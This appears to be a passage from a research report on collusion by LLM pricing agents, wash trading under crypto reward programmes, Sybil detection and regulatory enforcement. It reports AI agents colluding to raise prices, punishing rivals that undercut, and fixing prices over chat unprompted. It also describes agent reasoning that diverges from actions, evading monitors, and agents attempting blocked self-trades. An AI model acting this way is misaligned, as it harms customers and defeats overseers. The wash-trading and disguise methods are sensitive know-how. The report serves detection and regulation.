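| Four Claude | 79% | 1.91 | 19 |
| Four Gemini | 72% | 2.29 | 19 |
| Four DeepSeek | 24% | 1.51 | 14 |
| Four GPT | −15% | 2.62 | 0 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 92% | 2.08 | 20 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 33% | 1.56 | 16 |
| One of each | 2% | 1.41 | 5 |

Mixed markets as a whole were not significantly less collusive than markets with one model, and Gemini and Claude together came closest to a perfect cartel. Only the market with all four models was clearly less collusive than the average single-model market. Keppo and colleagues found only a modest price increase with four sellers, but the result with four Claude sellers shows that this number does not guarantee a modest increase.

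The GPT result shows that profit can be a misleading measure of collusion. The GPT sellers charged more than a cartel would and lost so many customers that their profits fell below the competitive level. An investigator who looked only at profits would call this market competitive.

Keppo and colleagues defend judging agents by outcomes, because customers pay the same high price whatever causes it and nobody can fully explain how an LLM reaches its decisions. Those are good reasons to measure the harm, but the cause matters when choosing a remedy. A new competitor with lower prices can take customers from agents that follow a fixed rule, but agents that punish undercutting may scare it off. If the agents misunderstand the market, better instructions might be enough.

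### Agents that share a model

Separately owned agents built on the same model may act alike without responding to one another, which is the main difficulty in inferring collusion from behaviour. In Lee's experiment, all 220 Gemini sellers opened at exactly 3.00 and all 220 Claude sellers at 2.50. None had yet seen a rival's price, so they could not have been coordinating. If four firms charged exactly 3.00 on the day they entered a market, an investigator who didn't know they used the same model would probably suspect an agreement.

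In four of the twenty all-Gemini markets, every seller kept its starting price of 3.00 throughout and earned less than half the competitive profit. The agents called this a stable cooperative equilibrium, but a competent cartel would not choose a price that earned so little. The agents seem to have mistaken a shared starting point for successful cooperation.

After the first 30 periods, Gemini and Claude sellers also rarely punished undercutting. A Gemini seller lowered its price in response to a new undercut only 22% of the time, and a Claude seller 18%. High prices persisted with little retaliation, though fear of retaliation may still have discouraged rivals from undercutting.

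A shared prompt can also help agents collude. In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents*, Tian (2026) had an LLM use records of earlier markets to repeatedly revise the instructions that two sellers shared. After three revisions, the sellers' prices were steadier and each seller's profit was closer to its share of a monopolist's profit, but their total profit didn't change significantly. A company that supplied such a prompt to competing customers could align their prices without any contact between them.

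Dou and colleagues compare speculators that rely on similar underlying models to a hub-and-spoke conspiracy, in which competitors coordinate through a common supplier. The comparison fits when a supplier designs its product to keep prices high, but less well when firms happen to choose the same popular model. A shared model doesn't rule out collusion in either case, because copies of one agent can also learn to punish each other.

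### Forcing one agent to cheat

Tran and Yu measured punishment directly. They paused a running market, copied it, and forced one seller in the copy to cut its price for one period. Both versions then continued with the same random choices, as far as the software allowed, so any difference between the two versions in the rival's next price was its response to the cut.

For example, suppose both sellers charge 1.81 and one is forced to drop to 1.63 in the copy. If the rival also goes to 1.63 in the copy but stays at 1.81 in the original, it has matched the whole cut, and its response is 1. A seller that maximises only current profit would have a response between 0.29 and 0.44 in this market. Tran and Yu counted a response as punishment if it was larger than that and the cut was unprofitable.

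Tran and Yu's clearest result comes from a small open model, Qwen3-0.6B, which they trained with reinforcement learning against two kinds of rival, one that copied the agent's last price and one that often undercut it. They then paired each trained agent with a copy of itself.

| Training rival | Price | Profit relative to competition | Response to a 10% cut | Effect of the cut on the cheat's profit |
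|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the agent's last price | Twice cost | 1.50 times | 0 | Gains 0.39 |
| Often undercuts the agent | Twice cost | 1.49 times | 1 | Loses 0.18 |

The last column is in units of one period's competitive profit. Both pairs looked like cartels, but only the second punished cheating. The first agent had learned not to undercut a rival that would respond, but it had not learned to respond when undercut. The second had learned that matching a cut earned more in the next period. When two copies of it competed, this matching made cuts unprofitable, although nobody had trained the agent to collude or deter.

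The punishment was unreliable. The table shows one training run, but the agents trained against an undercutting rival punished price cuts effectively in only four of nine runs. Even in pairs that kept prices high, an agent could profit by cutting its price by up to 5%. Tran and Yu's trained models were also small, and larger ones might learn different behavior.

Of nine kinds of LLM agents given only a prompt, only one, which ran on GPT-5.2, punished price cuts. It matched a 10% cut in full, while a seller maximising current profit would have matched about 37% of it. But only two of its eight sessions reached cartel-like prices, and its average profit was not significantly above the competitive level. High prices can also occur without punishment.

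The experiment also weakens the evidence from the relation between sellers' prices. An agent that cared only about current profit had no reason to punish, yet it produced the same kind of positive δ as the GPT-4 agents. The relation would be useless for the two trained pairs because their prices hardly ever changed.

A forced cut has blind spots too. An agent that punishes only repeated or very large undercutting would pass a test with one modest cut. *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* by Seredyński and Tsaousoglou (2026) therefore combines three tests, in a simulated market with four power generators:

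- A generator starts to maximise its immediate profit. Do the others respond in a way that lowers its profit, and later return to their old bids?
- The agents learn again, with little memory and little concern for the future. Do prices and profits fall?
- The generators switch, one after another, to maximising immediate profit. Do the first to switch gain initially and then end up worse off?

Some of their simulations produced high profits and test results consistent with collusion, while others produced high profits but no clear evidence of collusion in the tests. The second test is useful for checking whether high prices come from the default behavior of a model the agents share. If agents charge just as much when they have no reason to consider the future, the threat of punishment can't explain the price. Keppo and colleagues' shortsighted pairs passed a simple version of this test by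 charging competitive prices.

### Tests for a live market

A regulator can apply price screens to a live market without the traders' cooperation. These screens look for suspicious prices or profits, such as spreads that stay wide when costs fall, or sellers whose prices match to the cent for months. But screens need a good estimate of the competitive price. In the data-feed example, an investigator who thought a call cost 2 cents to serve, when it cost 5, would mistake a competitive price for a fully collusive one. Identical prices are even less reliable as evidence of collusion if the sellers may share a model. Screens are best for choosing which markets to investigate.

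Messages between agents can be much stronger evidence of collusion than any pattern of prices, because they can show an agreement more clearly. In the simulated auctions of *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents*, agents used an optional chat channel to fix prices, though they had not been instructed to collude. One wrote to another, "Let's set all asks at 63 next cycle". Investigators need access to the agents' logs to read such messages, and tacit collusion doesn't produce any.

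Prompts can also provide evidence of collusion, such as an instruction to match every price cut and then return to the old price. Tian's revised prompts spelled out how sellers should set their prices relative to each other. A harmless prompt is only weak evidence against collusion, however, since neither of Fish and colleagues' prompts asked for high prices. A prompt that warns against collusion is also weak evidence. In Garra's experiment, a warning lowered prices but left some above the competitive level, and Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) also found in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* that warnings were often not enough.

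An agent's written reasoning is weaker evidence than its messages, because it doesn't have to match what the agent does. In Tran and Yu's tests, GPT-5.2 mentioned price wars or retaliation in 46% of its responses, and it did retaliate. Other models mentioned them in up to 16% of responses but didn't retaliate. Lee and Park (2026) tested nine LLMs in *Faithful yet Collusive* and concluded that monitoring this reasoning alone can't protect against collusion. The model whose reasoning best matched its decisions still charged more than the competitive price.

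Forcing one agent to deviate is the best test of whether the others punish it, but a regulator can't pause a real market and copy it. It could use its own trading agent to undercut the suspects. Without an untouched copy to compare against, it would have to repeat the test many times to separate a response from ordinary price changes. The test would also change the market. When Garra added a third seller that set random prices, the other two cut their prices below the competitive benchmark for that market. Lower prices might be good for customers, but the change would make the original behaviour harder to measure.

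Studying accidental price cuts is less intrusive than forcing an agent to deviate. A software fault, a new competitor or a switch to another model may cause one seller to cut its price for reasons that don't affect its rivals' costs. A regulator can compare the rivals' response with what happens in similar markets where no seller cut its price. Of the methods that need no access to the agents, this is the closest substitute for a forced deviation, but such cuts may be rare, and an investigator has to show that the cut didn't reflect a change that affected all sellers.

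A regulator with legal access to the agents could run copies of them in a simulated market and force the cuts there. It would need each agent's model, prompt, memory and settings, as well as a realistic model of the customers. Even then, the copies may behave differently. When Tran and Yu ran two copies without forcing a cut, the copies made the same choices 94–98% of the time if the researchers ran the model themselves, but only 23–45% of the time if they used OpenAI's service. These differences add noise rather than bias, so a regulator could compensate with more runs. More runs would not help if the provider had withdrawn the model before the investigation began.

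## Reward programmes and the cost of faking activity

A fake trade is profitable whenever the reward for it exceeds its cost. Even before anyone examines any trades, the terms of a reward programme therefore give a rough idea of how much fake trading to expect.

### How programmes pay for activity

An exchange with maker rebates pays traders when others fill their resting orders, usually out of the fee it charges the other side. With trading rewards, a marketplace divides a pool of its own tokens among traders in proportion to their volume. Points are similar, but users find out what they are worth only after collecting them. DL News reported that the crypto exchange Lighter gave a quarter of its tokens to users who had earned points. Airdrops often pay a set amount to each wallet that used a service before a certain date. Leaderboards pay more to users who rank higher. After the first season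 of its launch programme, the derivatives exchange dYdX (2024) sorted traders into leagues from Bronze to Platinum, with larger prize pools in the higher leagues.

A programme that pays strictly by volume rewards fake trades, though a trader gains nothing by splitting the same volume among ten accounts. Paying per account instead removes the reward for extra trades once an account qualifies, but it rewards opening fake accounts. Organisers therefore have trouble discouraging one kind of fake activity without encouraging the other.

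### When faking pays

Suppose an exchange divides a pool of R dollars in proportion to volume, and total volume is V. Each dollar of volume then earns R/V. If a dollar of fake volume costs c dollars to produce, adding more of it pays as long as R/V is greater than c. Wash traders keep adding volume until it no longer pays, so the total approaches

V = R ÷ c.

Suppose the reward pool is $10 million. The exchange charges 0.05% to the trader who fills a resting order and pays a 0.01% rebate to the trader who placed it. A wash trader who takes both sides of a trade pays the difference, 0.04%, so total volume approaches $10 million ÷ 0.0004 = $25 billion, the point at which net fees equal the pool.

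When honest volume is below $25 billion, wash traders make up the difference, so total volume is $25 billion. They add $20 billion if honest volume is $5 billion, and $10 billion if it is $15 billion. Faking stops only when honest volume alone reaches $25 billion.

The exchange may not mind the wash trading. With $5 billion of honest volume, the wash traders collect $8 million from the reward pool and pay $8 million in fees. Honest traders pay another $2 million in fees, so the exchange recovers the whole $10 million pool and can advertise five times its real volume. It gains even more if it pays the rewards in tokens it created.

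The formula assumes that nobody detects the fakes, that the rewards hold their value, and that many wash traders with enough capital compete for the pool. A lone wash trader would stop at a lower volume, because each extra dollar of fake trading reduces the reward on all the others. With $5 billion of honest volume, a lone trader's profit would peak at about $3.1 million, when total volume is $11.2 billion. Ten equal wash traders would push the total to $23 billion. If trading is free, as it was on Polymarket while many users hoped for an airdrop, the formula gives no upper limit, and only time and capital limit the faking.

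### LooksRare's trading rewards

The NFT marketplace LooksRare opened on 10 January 2022 and split a daily pool of tokens among its users in proportion to their trading volume that day. NFT wash trading peaked on 11 January, according to *The Dark Side of NFTs* (2023).

In *A Game of NFTs*, La Morgia, Mei and colleagues (2022) looked for groups of accounts that passed the same NFT around. They counted a group as wash traders if, for example, it ended with a zero balance, had a common funder, or sent its money to one account afterwards. By 18 January, the groups they counted had produced $3.3 billion of trading on LooksRare, 85% of its volume. On OpenSea, which had no trading rewards like those on LooksRare, the share was 0.5%.

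In one case, two accounts sold the same NFT to each other eight times in less than an hour.

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Volume | $19.3 million |
| Tokens received as rewards | $1.49 million |
| LooksRare's 2% fee and network fees | $0.39 million |
| Profit | $1.10 million |

The reward was 7.7% of the volume and the cost was 2.0%. Total volume could therefore have almost quadrupled before this kind of trading became unprofitable, provided the token kept its price.

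About 80% of the wash trading operations on LooksRare that claimed rewards made a profit. Wash traders who hoped to resell an NFT at a higher price on marketplaces without rewards made money only about half the time. La Morgia and colleagues estimated that successful LooksRare operations gained $1.06 million on average. That figure may be too high because they credited each operation with the first reward its accounts claimed afterwards. If an account wash traded several NFTs before claiming, they could have counted the same reward tokens more than once.

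LooksRare later raised its fees and limited its daily rewards, but *Non-fungible token transactions* (2022) found signs that many users continued to exploit the system. The formula predicts this, since a higher c or a smaller R reduces fake volume but doesn't eliminate it until R/c falls below honest volume. X2Y2, a rival marketplace that also offered rewards, charged only 0.5%, according to *Unveiling Wash Trading in Popular NFT Markets* (2024). At that fee, the same reward pool would support four times as much volume as at LooksRare's 2%.

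### Screening at dYdX and Aster

dYdX's launch programme set aside $20 million in tokens over six months to attract traders to its new blockchain. Chaos Labs screened the trades with a circle search similar to Victor and Weintraud's. Its staff then reviewed the results, and the programme excluded suspicious trades from the rewards. In the first season they flagged $0.5 billion of $9.8 billion in volume, or 5.4%. It came from 11 of 2,357 traders, which is about 0.5% and not the 0.05% that Chaos Labs prints.

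That is far below the LooksRare figure, but the reason is unclear. The filter may have discouraged faking, or the rewards may have been too small to cover the fees. The search for circles may also have missed wallets that trade in chains, as it does on Polymarket. Chaos Labs was assessing its own filter and does not report how many traders were wrongly flagged.

Nobody outside an exchange can run such a filter if the exchange hides its accounts. The Block's *Aster's token drops 10% after DefiLlama head raises wash trading concerns* (2025) reported that on 5 October 2025 the data site DefiLlama stopped listing derivatives volume for the exchange Aster. Aster's volume had reached $100 billion a day and moved almost exactly in step with that of Binance, a much larger exchange. According to Unchained, DefiLlama's founder said the listing would stay down until Aster provided data on who was making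 and filling orders.

Some correlation is normal, because the same news drives trading everywhere and some traders buy on one exchange while selling on another. An almost perfect correlation is suspicious, but it can't show who traded with whom. The missing data made it impossible to prove wash trading or, as DL News' *Aster’s $100bn perp volume was ‘suspicious’. But was it fake?* noted, to rule it out.

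### Whom the airdrop filters removed

Airdrop organisers mostly look for fake accounts. Hop, a service that moves tokens between blockchains, rewarded wallets in 2022 for making at least two transfers worth $1,000 or more in total. Each qualifying wallet received tokens worth about $44, multiplied by up to three for larger transfers and again for early use. Transfers beyond $3,000 earned nothing more. Without the early-use bonus, moving $30,000 through one wallet would earn $131, while splitting it evenly across ten wallets would earn $1,310.

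Luo, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Resilient Airdrop Mechanisms*, studied 150 groups of wallets that users had reported and Hop had disqualified. In 83 of them, a single account had funded more than 80% of the other wallets. If Hop had paid these groups, 69% would have made a profit, usually less than $10,000. The others would still have lost money, because they spent more on fees than the airdrop was worth. Farmers who were not caught may have done better or worse.

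LayerZero, which carries messages between blockchains, invited farmers to turn themselves in before its 2024 airdrop. Those who confessed would keep 15% of their tokens, crypto.news reported. LayerZero said that farmers it caught would get nothing and that outsiders who exposed a Sybil would receive 10% of the Sybil's tokens. In a model by Luo and colleagues, a farmer confesses if the share on offer is at least as large as the chance of escaping detection. An offer of 15% would therefore persuade only farmers who thought they had at least an 85% chance of being caught.

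LayerZero initially flagged more than two million wallets, then tightened its criteria to reduce mistakes and published a preliminary list of about 800,000, The Defiant reported. The change cleared well over a million wallets, and nobody knows how many of them were honest. Of the 6 million wallets that had used LayerZero, 1.28 million eventually qualified, according to The Block (2024). The rest weren't all Sybils, since a wallet could also fail to qualify because it had too little activity.

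The Linea blockchain had users complete a proof of humanity before it checked for Sybils. According to Polk's *Linea Airdrop Sybil Detection*, the analytics firm Nansen then examined the remaining 1,297,203 addresses and initially flagged 50% of them. Because many honest users have several wallets, Nansen relaxed its limits to target larger groups, typically of around 20 wallets, and removed 516,960 addresses, or 40%. A careful farmer with ten wallets could probably have kept all of them eligible for the airdrop.

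According to CryptoRank, Linea restored about 3,500 addresses after users appealed. That is 0.7% of the addresses Nansen removed. The true share of wrongful exclusions could be much higher, since some honest users never appeal and others can't prove their wallets are independent.

A complaint on Linea's forum, *Restoring Justice for Affected Linea Users After the AdsPower Hack*, describes another kind of mistake. A hacker had broken into many people's wallets and linked them to his own, so the victims looked like one group. According to the complaint, Linea then added 13,586 addresses to its blocklist and gave their owners no chance to appeal. The complaint comes from people who wanted their tokens back, but the mechanism is plausible because tests based on shared funding don't show whether the owner or a thief made a transfer.

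Appeals also affect the data researchers use. *Detecting Sybil Addresses in Blockchain Airdrops* (2025) took its labels from a Binance airdrop, in which 23,240 of 193,701 addresses counted as confirmed Sybils because their owners had lost an appeal or never made one. An honest owner who missed the notice would also be labelled a Sybil, and a model trained on these labels would learn to flag similar people.

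### Remedies and what they cost honest users

Most remedies change one part of the formula. Suppose each fake account produces v dollars of volume and costs k dollars to open. The organiser disqualifies it with probability p, keeps its reward and seizes a deposit of D dollars. Wash traders then break even when

V = (1 − p) × R ÷ [c + (k + pD) ÷ v].

The table applies this to the $10 million pool. In the rows with a cap, only the first $100,000 of each account's volume earns rewards, so v is $100,000.

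| Change | Total volume | Cost to honest users |
|---|---|---|
| None | $25.0 billion | Wash traders take much of the pool |
| Trading cost doubles to 0.08% | $12.5 billion | All trades cost more, including those that earn no reward |
| A filter disqualifies half the fake accounts | $12.5 billion | Some honest users lose their rewards by mistake |
| Payment comes later, and 30% of fake accounts lapse first | $17.5 billion | Honest users wait, and some lapse too |
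| Cap; a new account costs $1 | $24.4 billion | Heavy traders earn nothing above the cap |
| Cap; an identity check raises the cost of an account to $50 | $11.1 billion | Less privacy, and no access without accepted documents |
| Cap; $1 accounts with a $100 deposit; the filter catches 20% | $13.1 billion | Money is locked up, and lost if the filter errs |

A per-account cap does almost nothing when accounts are cheap to create. Fees deter faking without identifying anyone, and the fall in x402 payments after Coinbase's facilitator began charging is consistent with that. While faking continues, honest traders in the programme also get a fee increase back, because it reduces fake volume and so raises their share of the reward pool. LayerZero's airdrop had something like a fee, a required donation from everyone who claimed tokens, which some users resented.

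A filter is much weaker if the organiser shares the forfeited rewards among the remaining users, because fakers who escape detection get part of them. LayerZero shared out the 85% of their rewards that confessing farmers gave up. In the example with $5 billion of honest volume, disqualifying half the fake volume cuts faking from $20 billion to $7.5 billion if the exchange keeps the forfeited rewards, but only to $15 billion if it shares them.

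Delay works best together with audits. Javarone, Leonardos and Ventre (2026), in *NFT-Based Reward Mechanisms*, model a programme that pays r dollars per account after T periods. In each period, a share q of a farmer's accounts stays eligible, and each account has a probability d of exposure as a fake. Exposing one account costs the farmer the rewards of every account and a penalty of F dollars. Farming can't pay if

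r × q^T ≤ k + T × F × [−ln(1 − d)].

The left side is the expected reward from one more account, and the right side is the account's cost plus the extra risk it brings to the whole group. In the paper's example, the reward is 100, an account costs a farmer 10, and the penalty is 50. A farmer's account stays eligible with probability 0.85 per period and an honest one with probability 0.95. Without audits, the organiser has to delay the reward by 14.2 periods to stop farming, by which time 52% of honest participants have lost their reward. If the organiser also audits 30% of accounts each period and recognises 60% of the fakes it audits, a delay of 4.15 periods is enough, and only 19% of honest participants lose their reward. But the model assumes that the organiser can link all of a farmer's accounts, which is the hardest part in practice.

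Rewards based on how much money each user locks up or destroys remove the advantage of splitting across several accounts, but they favour people with more capital, as *The Cost of Sybils, Credible Commitments, and False-Name Proof Mechanisms* (2023) points out.

An organiser can also pay for a useful outcome instead of a count of activity. The dYdX Foundation says that in later seasons of the dYdX programme, rewards for volume gave more weight to less liquid markets and volatile periods. A wash trader faces more risk in volatile periods if a stranger takes one side of a trade. Less liquid markets may be safer for wash traders, because fewer strangers are there to interrupt. Paying for fees collected from new, independent customers would be closer to what an exchange wants, but the organiser would still have to establish that the customers are independent. Ordinary users who don't produce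 the chosen outcome would earn less.

Nansen removed 40% of the Linea addresses that had already passed a check meant to block fake accounts by requiring proof of a unique human. Either many farmers passed the check, perhaps with other people's help, or Nansen's later filter removed many real people.

### Cheap accounts and owners with many agents

AI agents lower the cost of creating a convincing account. If an agent can open an account and give it a plausible history for $1 instead of $50, volume in the table's capped programme rises from $11.1 billion back to $24.4 billion.

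Agents also weaken the case for delaying rewards, which assumes that farmers lose interest sooner than honest users. Software doesn't lose interest, and in the x402 data the fictitious payers stayed active much longer than customers of catalogued services. If farmers' accounts in the model by Javarone and colleagues lasted as long as honest ones, the delay would have to be 45 periods to stop farming on its own, but honest users would not find the programme worth joining if the delay were longer than 23.

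Varying the accounts' behaviour makes them harder to link. Bartnicki and Chudziak (2026), in *Compression-Based Behavioral Similarity for Open-World Sybil Discovery on Ethereum*, tested this on wallets from Hop's airdrop list. They turned each wallet's transactions into a string of symbols and compressed the strings with gzip, an ordinary file compressor. Two wallets run by the same script repeat each other's patterns, so their strings compressed together take up little more space than one compressed alone. If each compresses to 1,000 bytes and the pair to 1,200, the distance between them is (1,200 − 1,000) ÷ 1,000 = 0.2. The distance between unrelated wallets is closer to 1.

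Bartnicki and Chudziak then disguised the Sybil wallets by shifting the timing of transactions, adding ordinary-looking ones and swapping neighbours. At the highest level of disguise, a conventional trained classifier found 82% of the Sybils, down from 100%, while the compression method still found 98%. Without disguise, though, the classifier was more accurate overall, at 80% compared with 70%. The disguise left the underlying script in place. An AI agent that plans each wallet's activity separately may leave no common script, while honest customers of the same agent provider may share a script.

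Many of those honest customers will own more than one agent. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites security researchers who traced the more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, to about 17,000 people, or about 88 agents each. These agents are Sybils only if their owners present them as independent users, though that report treats the figures as evidence of fabricated identities.

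Rules that punish a whole group of linked accounts are especially hard on owners of many honest agents. Suppose an organiser audits 30% of accounts in each of four periods, and an audit wrongly rejects an honest account 5% of the time. Someone with one honest account has a 6% chance of losing the reward. If one rejection disqualifies every linked account, someone with 20 honest agents has a 70% chance of losing all their rewards.

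Organisers could count owners instead of agents. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) argues that proof of personhood doesn't work for agents, which have no body to scan and cost almost nothing to copy, and suggests deposits or statements from operators as possible substitutes. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) proposes tying every agent to a verified legal person or company. Either approach would let an owner declare 20 agents without being counted as 20 people. However, a verified owner could still trade between its own agents, and a reward farmer could register several companies.

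An exchange can avoid having to work out who owns each account by refunding each trader only part of the fees that trader paid. If it refunds half, a wash trade still costs the owner the other half, however many accounts or agents the owner has. The programme then amounts to a discount, which is less likely to attract new traders than a large pool of tokens. Someone who wants volume for its own sake can also still wash trade at half the usual fees.

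## Surveillance and enforcement by regulators and exchanges

In a regulated market, somebody usually knows who owns each account. Brokers check their customers' identities, exchanges record every order, and regulators can demand that information. The studies of Polymarket and x402 payments had to infer ownership because they didn't have it.

### What brokers, exchanges and regulators can see

A broker knows its customers but sees only the orders they send through it. If a trader sells through one broker and buys through another, each broker sees only one side of the trade, which looks ordinary. The exchange sees both sides, as well as orders that never became trades. CME Group requires every order to carry an operator ID identifying the person or automated-trading team responsible. A regulator can combine records from several exchanges. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA),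 the industry body that oversees US brokers, said in 2014 that its surveillance covered 90% of the listed share market, according to ThinkAdvisor's *SEC OKs FINRA Rule to Limit Self-Trading*.

Ownership records were central to a case described in FX News Group's *CME Group suspends trader from access to trading floor*. CME Group charged Rui-Chen Tsai over currency futures trades between accounts with common beneficial ownership, where Tsai entered some orders and his wife entered others. According to the charge, he wanted to move positions between the accounts and avoid margin calls (demands for more cash to cover possible losses). A test for inflated volume could easily have missed the trades because he wasn't trying to make the market look busy.

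Order records mattered more in the case reported in FX News Group's *CME Group suspends Vietnamese retail trader for five years*. CME Group alleged that Van Thi Quy placed a large order in soybean or soybean meal futures, left it resting in the book, then traded against it with a series of one-lot orders at the same price. A public trade record would show only a run of small trades, while the order record would show that they all hit one resting order and that the same person had placed the orders on both sides.

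Rejected orders can also be evidence, and they don't appear in a list of completed trades. *Who's trading your crypto?* (Ang, 2026) reports that AI agents repeatedly tried to submit trades on the crypto exchange Quidax on 19 and 20 September 2026. The research lab Transluce had documented the attempts, all of which failed.

### From an alert to a case

Suppose an exchange's surveillance program flags an account in a quiet futures contract. The account placed an offer to sell 60 lots, and over the next ten minutes, 60 separate buy orders under the same operator ID filled it. These were 60 of the contract's 75 trades that hour.

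A surveillance program needs a numerical threshold to raise an alert, but the rule it helps enforce doesn't set one. CME Group judges self-matching relative to the trader's own activity and the market's volume, so a human analyst has to decide whether 60 self-matched trades, for example, are a lot for a particular trader in a particular contract.

The analyst first looks for a mechanical cause of the self-match. The exchange builds some orders, called implied orders, from orders in related contracts. For instance, an order to buy March and sell June, combined with somebody's bid for June, implies a bid for March. A trader can sell into that bid without realising that it comes partly from their own order. CME Group presumes that such self-matches are unintentional unless there is evidence to the contrary.

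Investigators can next examine the sequence of orders. A market-making agent may cross its own old quote when the price jumps, as Claude Sonnet 5.5 did in TradeGauntlet. This would probably produce a few matches around the price move, after which the agent would replace its quotes. Sixty small purchases against an unchanged offer at an unchanged price are much harder to explain that way.

If the pattern still looks deliberate, the exchange can ask the broker and the trader for an explanation. For an AI agent, the useful material would be its instructions, its logs and any earlier warnings its owner received. The exchange can then close the alert, warn the trader or bring a charge.

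Enforcement can be slow. CME Group charged Quy in August 2025 over trades in November and December 2023, about 20 months after the last trade. An agent could make many trades in that time, and its owner could replace the model several times.

### Self-match prevention

An exchange can also prevent self-matches. CME Group lets firms attach a self-match prevention ID to their orders. If two orders from commonly owned accounts carry the same ID, the exchange won't match them.

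The tool is optional, and it doesn't prevent matches that involve implied orders or orders entered before the market opens. It also can't prevent an indirect wash trade, in which one account sells to an outsider and another account with the same owner buys back at a similar price. CME Group prohibits indirect wash trades too, if the trader knew or should have known that the orders would remove or strictly limit the market risk.

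A dishonest owner can leave off the self-match prevention ID, but the tool still helps detection because it prevents accidental self-trades. If nearly all honest firms used it, a trade between two accounts of one owner would be stronger evidence of a deliberate wash trade than it is today. The exchange should also keep records of blocked orders, since these were the only sign of Sonnet's attempts in TradeGauntlet.

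### Where the rules require intent

The Commodity Exchange Act governs US futures and swaps. Its *Prohibited transactions* section bans any transaction that is, or is commonly known as, a wash sale, and also bans fictitious sales. The wording of these bans doesn't mention the trader's state of mind, but the same section defines spoofing as placing orders "with the intent to cancel" them.

Enforcement considers intent, but CME Group's "should have known" standard makes the test fairly broad. Enforcement also extends to intermediaries. CME Group cites a CFTC ruling that anyone who accepts simultaneous buy and sell orders has a duty to ask whether they are genuine. A broker that receives opposing orders from two agents of one customer would be unwise to pass them on without asking.

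For shares and other securities, the main provision is section 9(a) of the Securities Exchange Act. It prohibits trades that involve no change in beneficial ownership, but only if the trader makes them "for the purpose of creating a false or misleading appearance of active trading". It also prohibits matched orders, in which a trader with the same purpose enters an order knowing that someone will enter an opposite one of about the same size and price at about the same time. This test is narrower than CME Group's. If Tsai had moved shares between accounts to avoid margin calls, that purpose would not have met the test in section 9(a)(1), although other rules might have applied.

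FINRA fills part of this gap by regulating how firms supervise their trading. Its *Regulatory Notice 14-28* (2014) explains an addition to Rule 5210 on self-trades, which are unintentional trades between orders from the same firm that leave the beneficial owner unchanged. Isolated self-trades are generally acceptable, but a firm must have procedures reasonably designed to review its trading for patterns of self-trades, and to prevent them, when the orders come from a single algorithm or trading desk, or from related algorithms or desks. A firm can break this rule even if nobody intends to deceive the market.

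FINRA presumes that algorithms are related if they belong to the smallest unit in a firm's system of internal controls. The firm can try to rebut this presumption, for example by showing that different people supervise the algorithms or that information barriers separate them. FINRA generally considers self-trades between unrelated algorithms to be genuine transactions.

European Union law can treat a trade as manipulation because of its effect, without proof of intent. The Market Abuse Regulation (MAR), which covers shares, bonds and derivatives, prohibits orders and trades that give, or are likely to give, a false or misleading signal about supply, demand or price. To defend such a trade, a trader must show both a legitimate reason and conformity with an accepted market practice, meaning one that a national regulator has formally recognised. The Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA)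 applies nearly the same test to crypto-assets, but requires only a legitimate reason as a defence. Both laws also require firms that professionally arrange or execute trades to have systems for detecting abuse. A separate EU directive requires criminal penalties for manipulation only when it is serious and intentional.

### Two agents of one firm

Suppose a brokerage firm runs two AI agents with separate accounts and strategies, under one supervisor. The firm tells them to make a profit and doesn't mention volume. In a month they trade with each other 400 times, producing 10% of the volume in a quiet market. Whether this breaks the rules depends on what they trade and where.

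| What they trade | Rule | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| US shares | Securities Exchange Act, section 9(a)(1) | No violation unless someone had the purpose of faking activity |
| US shares | FINRA Rule 5210 | Violation if the firm lacked reasonable procedures to find and prevent the pattern |
| Futures on a CME Group exchange | CME Group Rule 534 | Possible wash trades, because one team controls both agents and the matches are more than incidental |
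| Shares in the EU | MAR | Possible manipulation if the volume misled others; the firm has to justify the trades |
| Crypto-assets in the EU | MiCA | As under MAR, but a legitimate reason is enough |

The firm's best defence in the futures case would be that the agents are independent. CME Group accepts coincidental matches between algorithms run by fully independent traders in different groups, provided the orders are genuine and neither group knows of the other's orders. The firm must be able to demonstrate this, which is difficult when both agents have the same supervisor.

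Both CME Group and FINRA define independence mainly by who runs the algorithms, which can be misleading for AI agents. Agents on the same desk may run on different models and share no information, while agents on desks that never communicate may run on the same model, read the same news and react alike. Two identical market makers that update their quotes at the same time would post the same bid and ask, so they wouldn't trade with each other. But if one updates a moment before the other, its new bid may meet the other's old offer.

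The case is hardest when an agent's log contains a plan. Suppose the firm has joined a volume incentive programme, and one agent writes that trading with the other account would help to reach the target. The log now shows a purpose, but section 9(a) applies to what a "person" does, and nobody at the firm had that purpose. If an employee read the log and let the trading continue, a prosecutor would have a much better case. CME Group's standard is easier to apply, even if nobody read the log. CME Group warns participants in volume programmes that trades between commonly owned accounts will draw extra scrutiny, so a firm that gives agents a volume target without checking for such trades arguably should have known what might happen.

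Rules based on supervision and a trade's effect therefore suit unplanned self-dealing better than rules based on a trade's purpose. They also put more of the burden on honest firms, which have to monitor and explain trades that mislead nobody.

### The token that the FBI created

In October 2024, US prosecutors announced charges against 18 people and companies for manipulating crypto markets. *Eighteen Individuals and Entities Charged in International Operation Targeting Widespread Fraud*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for Massachusetts, describes these as the first criminal charges against financial services firms for wash trading in the cryptocurrency industry. Authorities seized more than $25 million in cryptocurrency and shut down trading bots that had faked volume in about 60 tokens.

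The defendants included four firms that called themselves market makers but, unlike those in the earlier examples, allegedly sold fake volume to companies that had issued tokens. To gather evidence, the FBI created a company called NexFundAI with its own token and sought their services. According to the charges, ZM Quant, CLS Global and MyTrade agreed to supply wash trades. Prosecutors accused the fourth firm, Gotbit, of similar work for other clients.

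The firms spoke openly with a customer they thought was genuine. On a video call, two ZM Quant employees allegedly offered to trade ten or twenty times a minute and explained that they used several wallets to keep the trading from looking fake. A CLS Global employee said of the firm's algorithm, "I know that it's wash trading". MyTrade's clients could set their daily fake volume on a dashboard, where the service was called "Volume Support".

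Clients bought volume for reasons unrelated to reward programmes, such as getting their tokens listed. MyTrade's founder allegedly said that high volume could persuade exchanges to waive their listing fees. Gotbit's founder, Aleksei Andriunin, said in a 2019 interview that his code helped tokens get onto larger exchanges and CoinMarketCap, a widely used price-tracking site.

| Firm | Evidence that prosecutors described | Outcome |
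|---|---|---|
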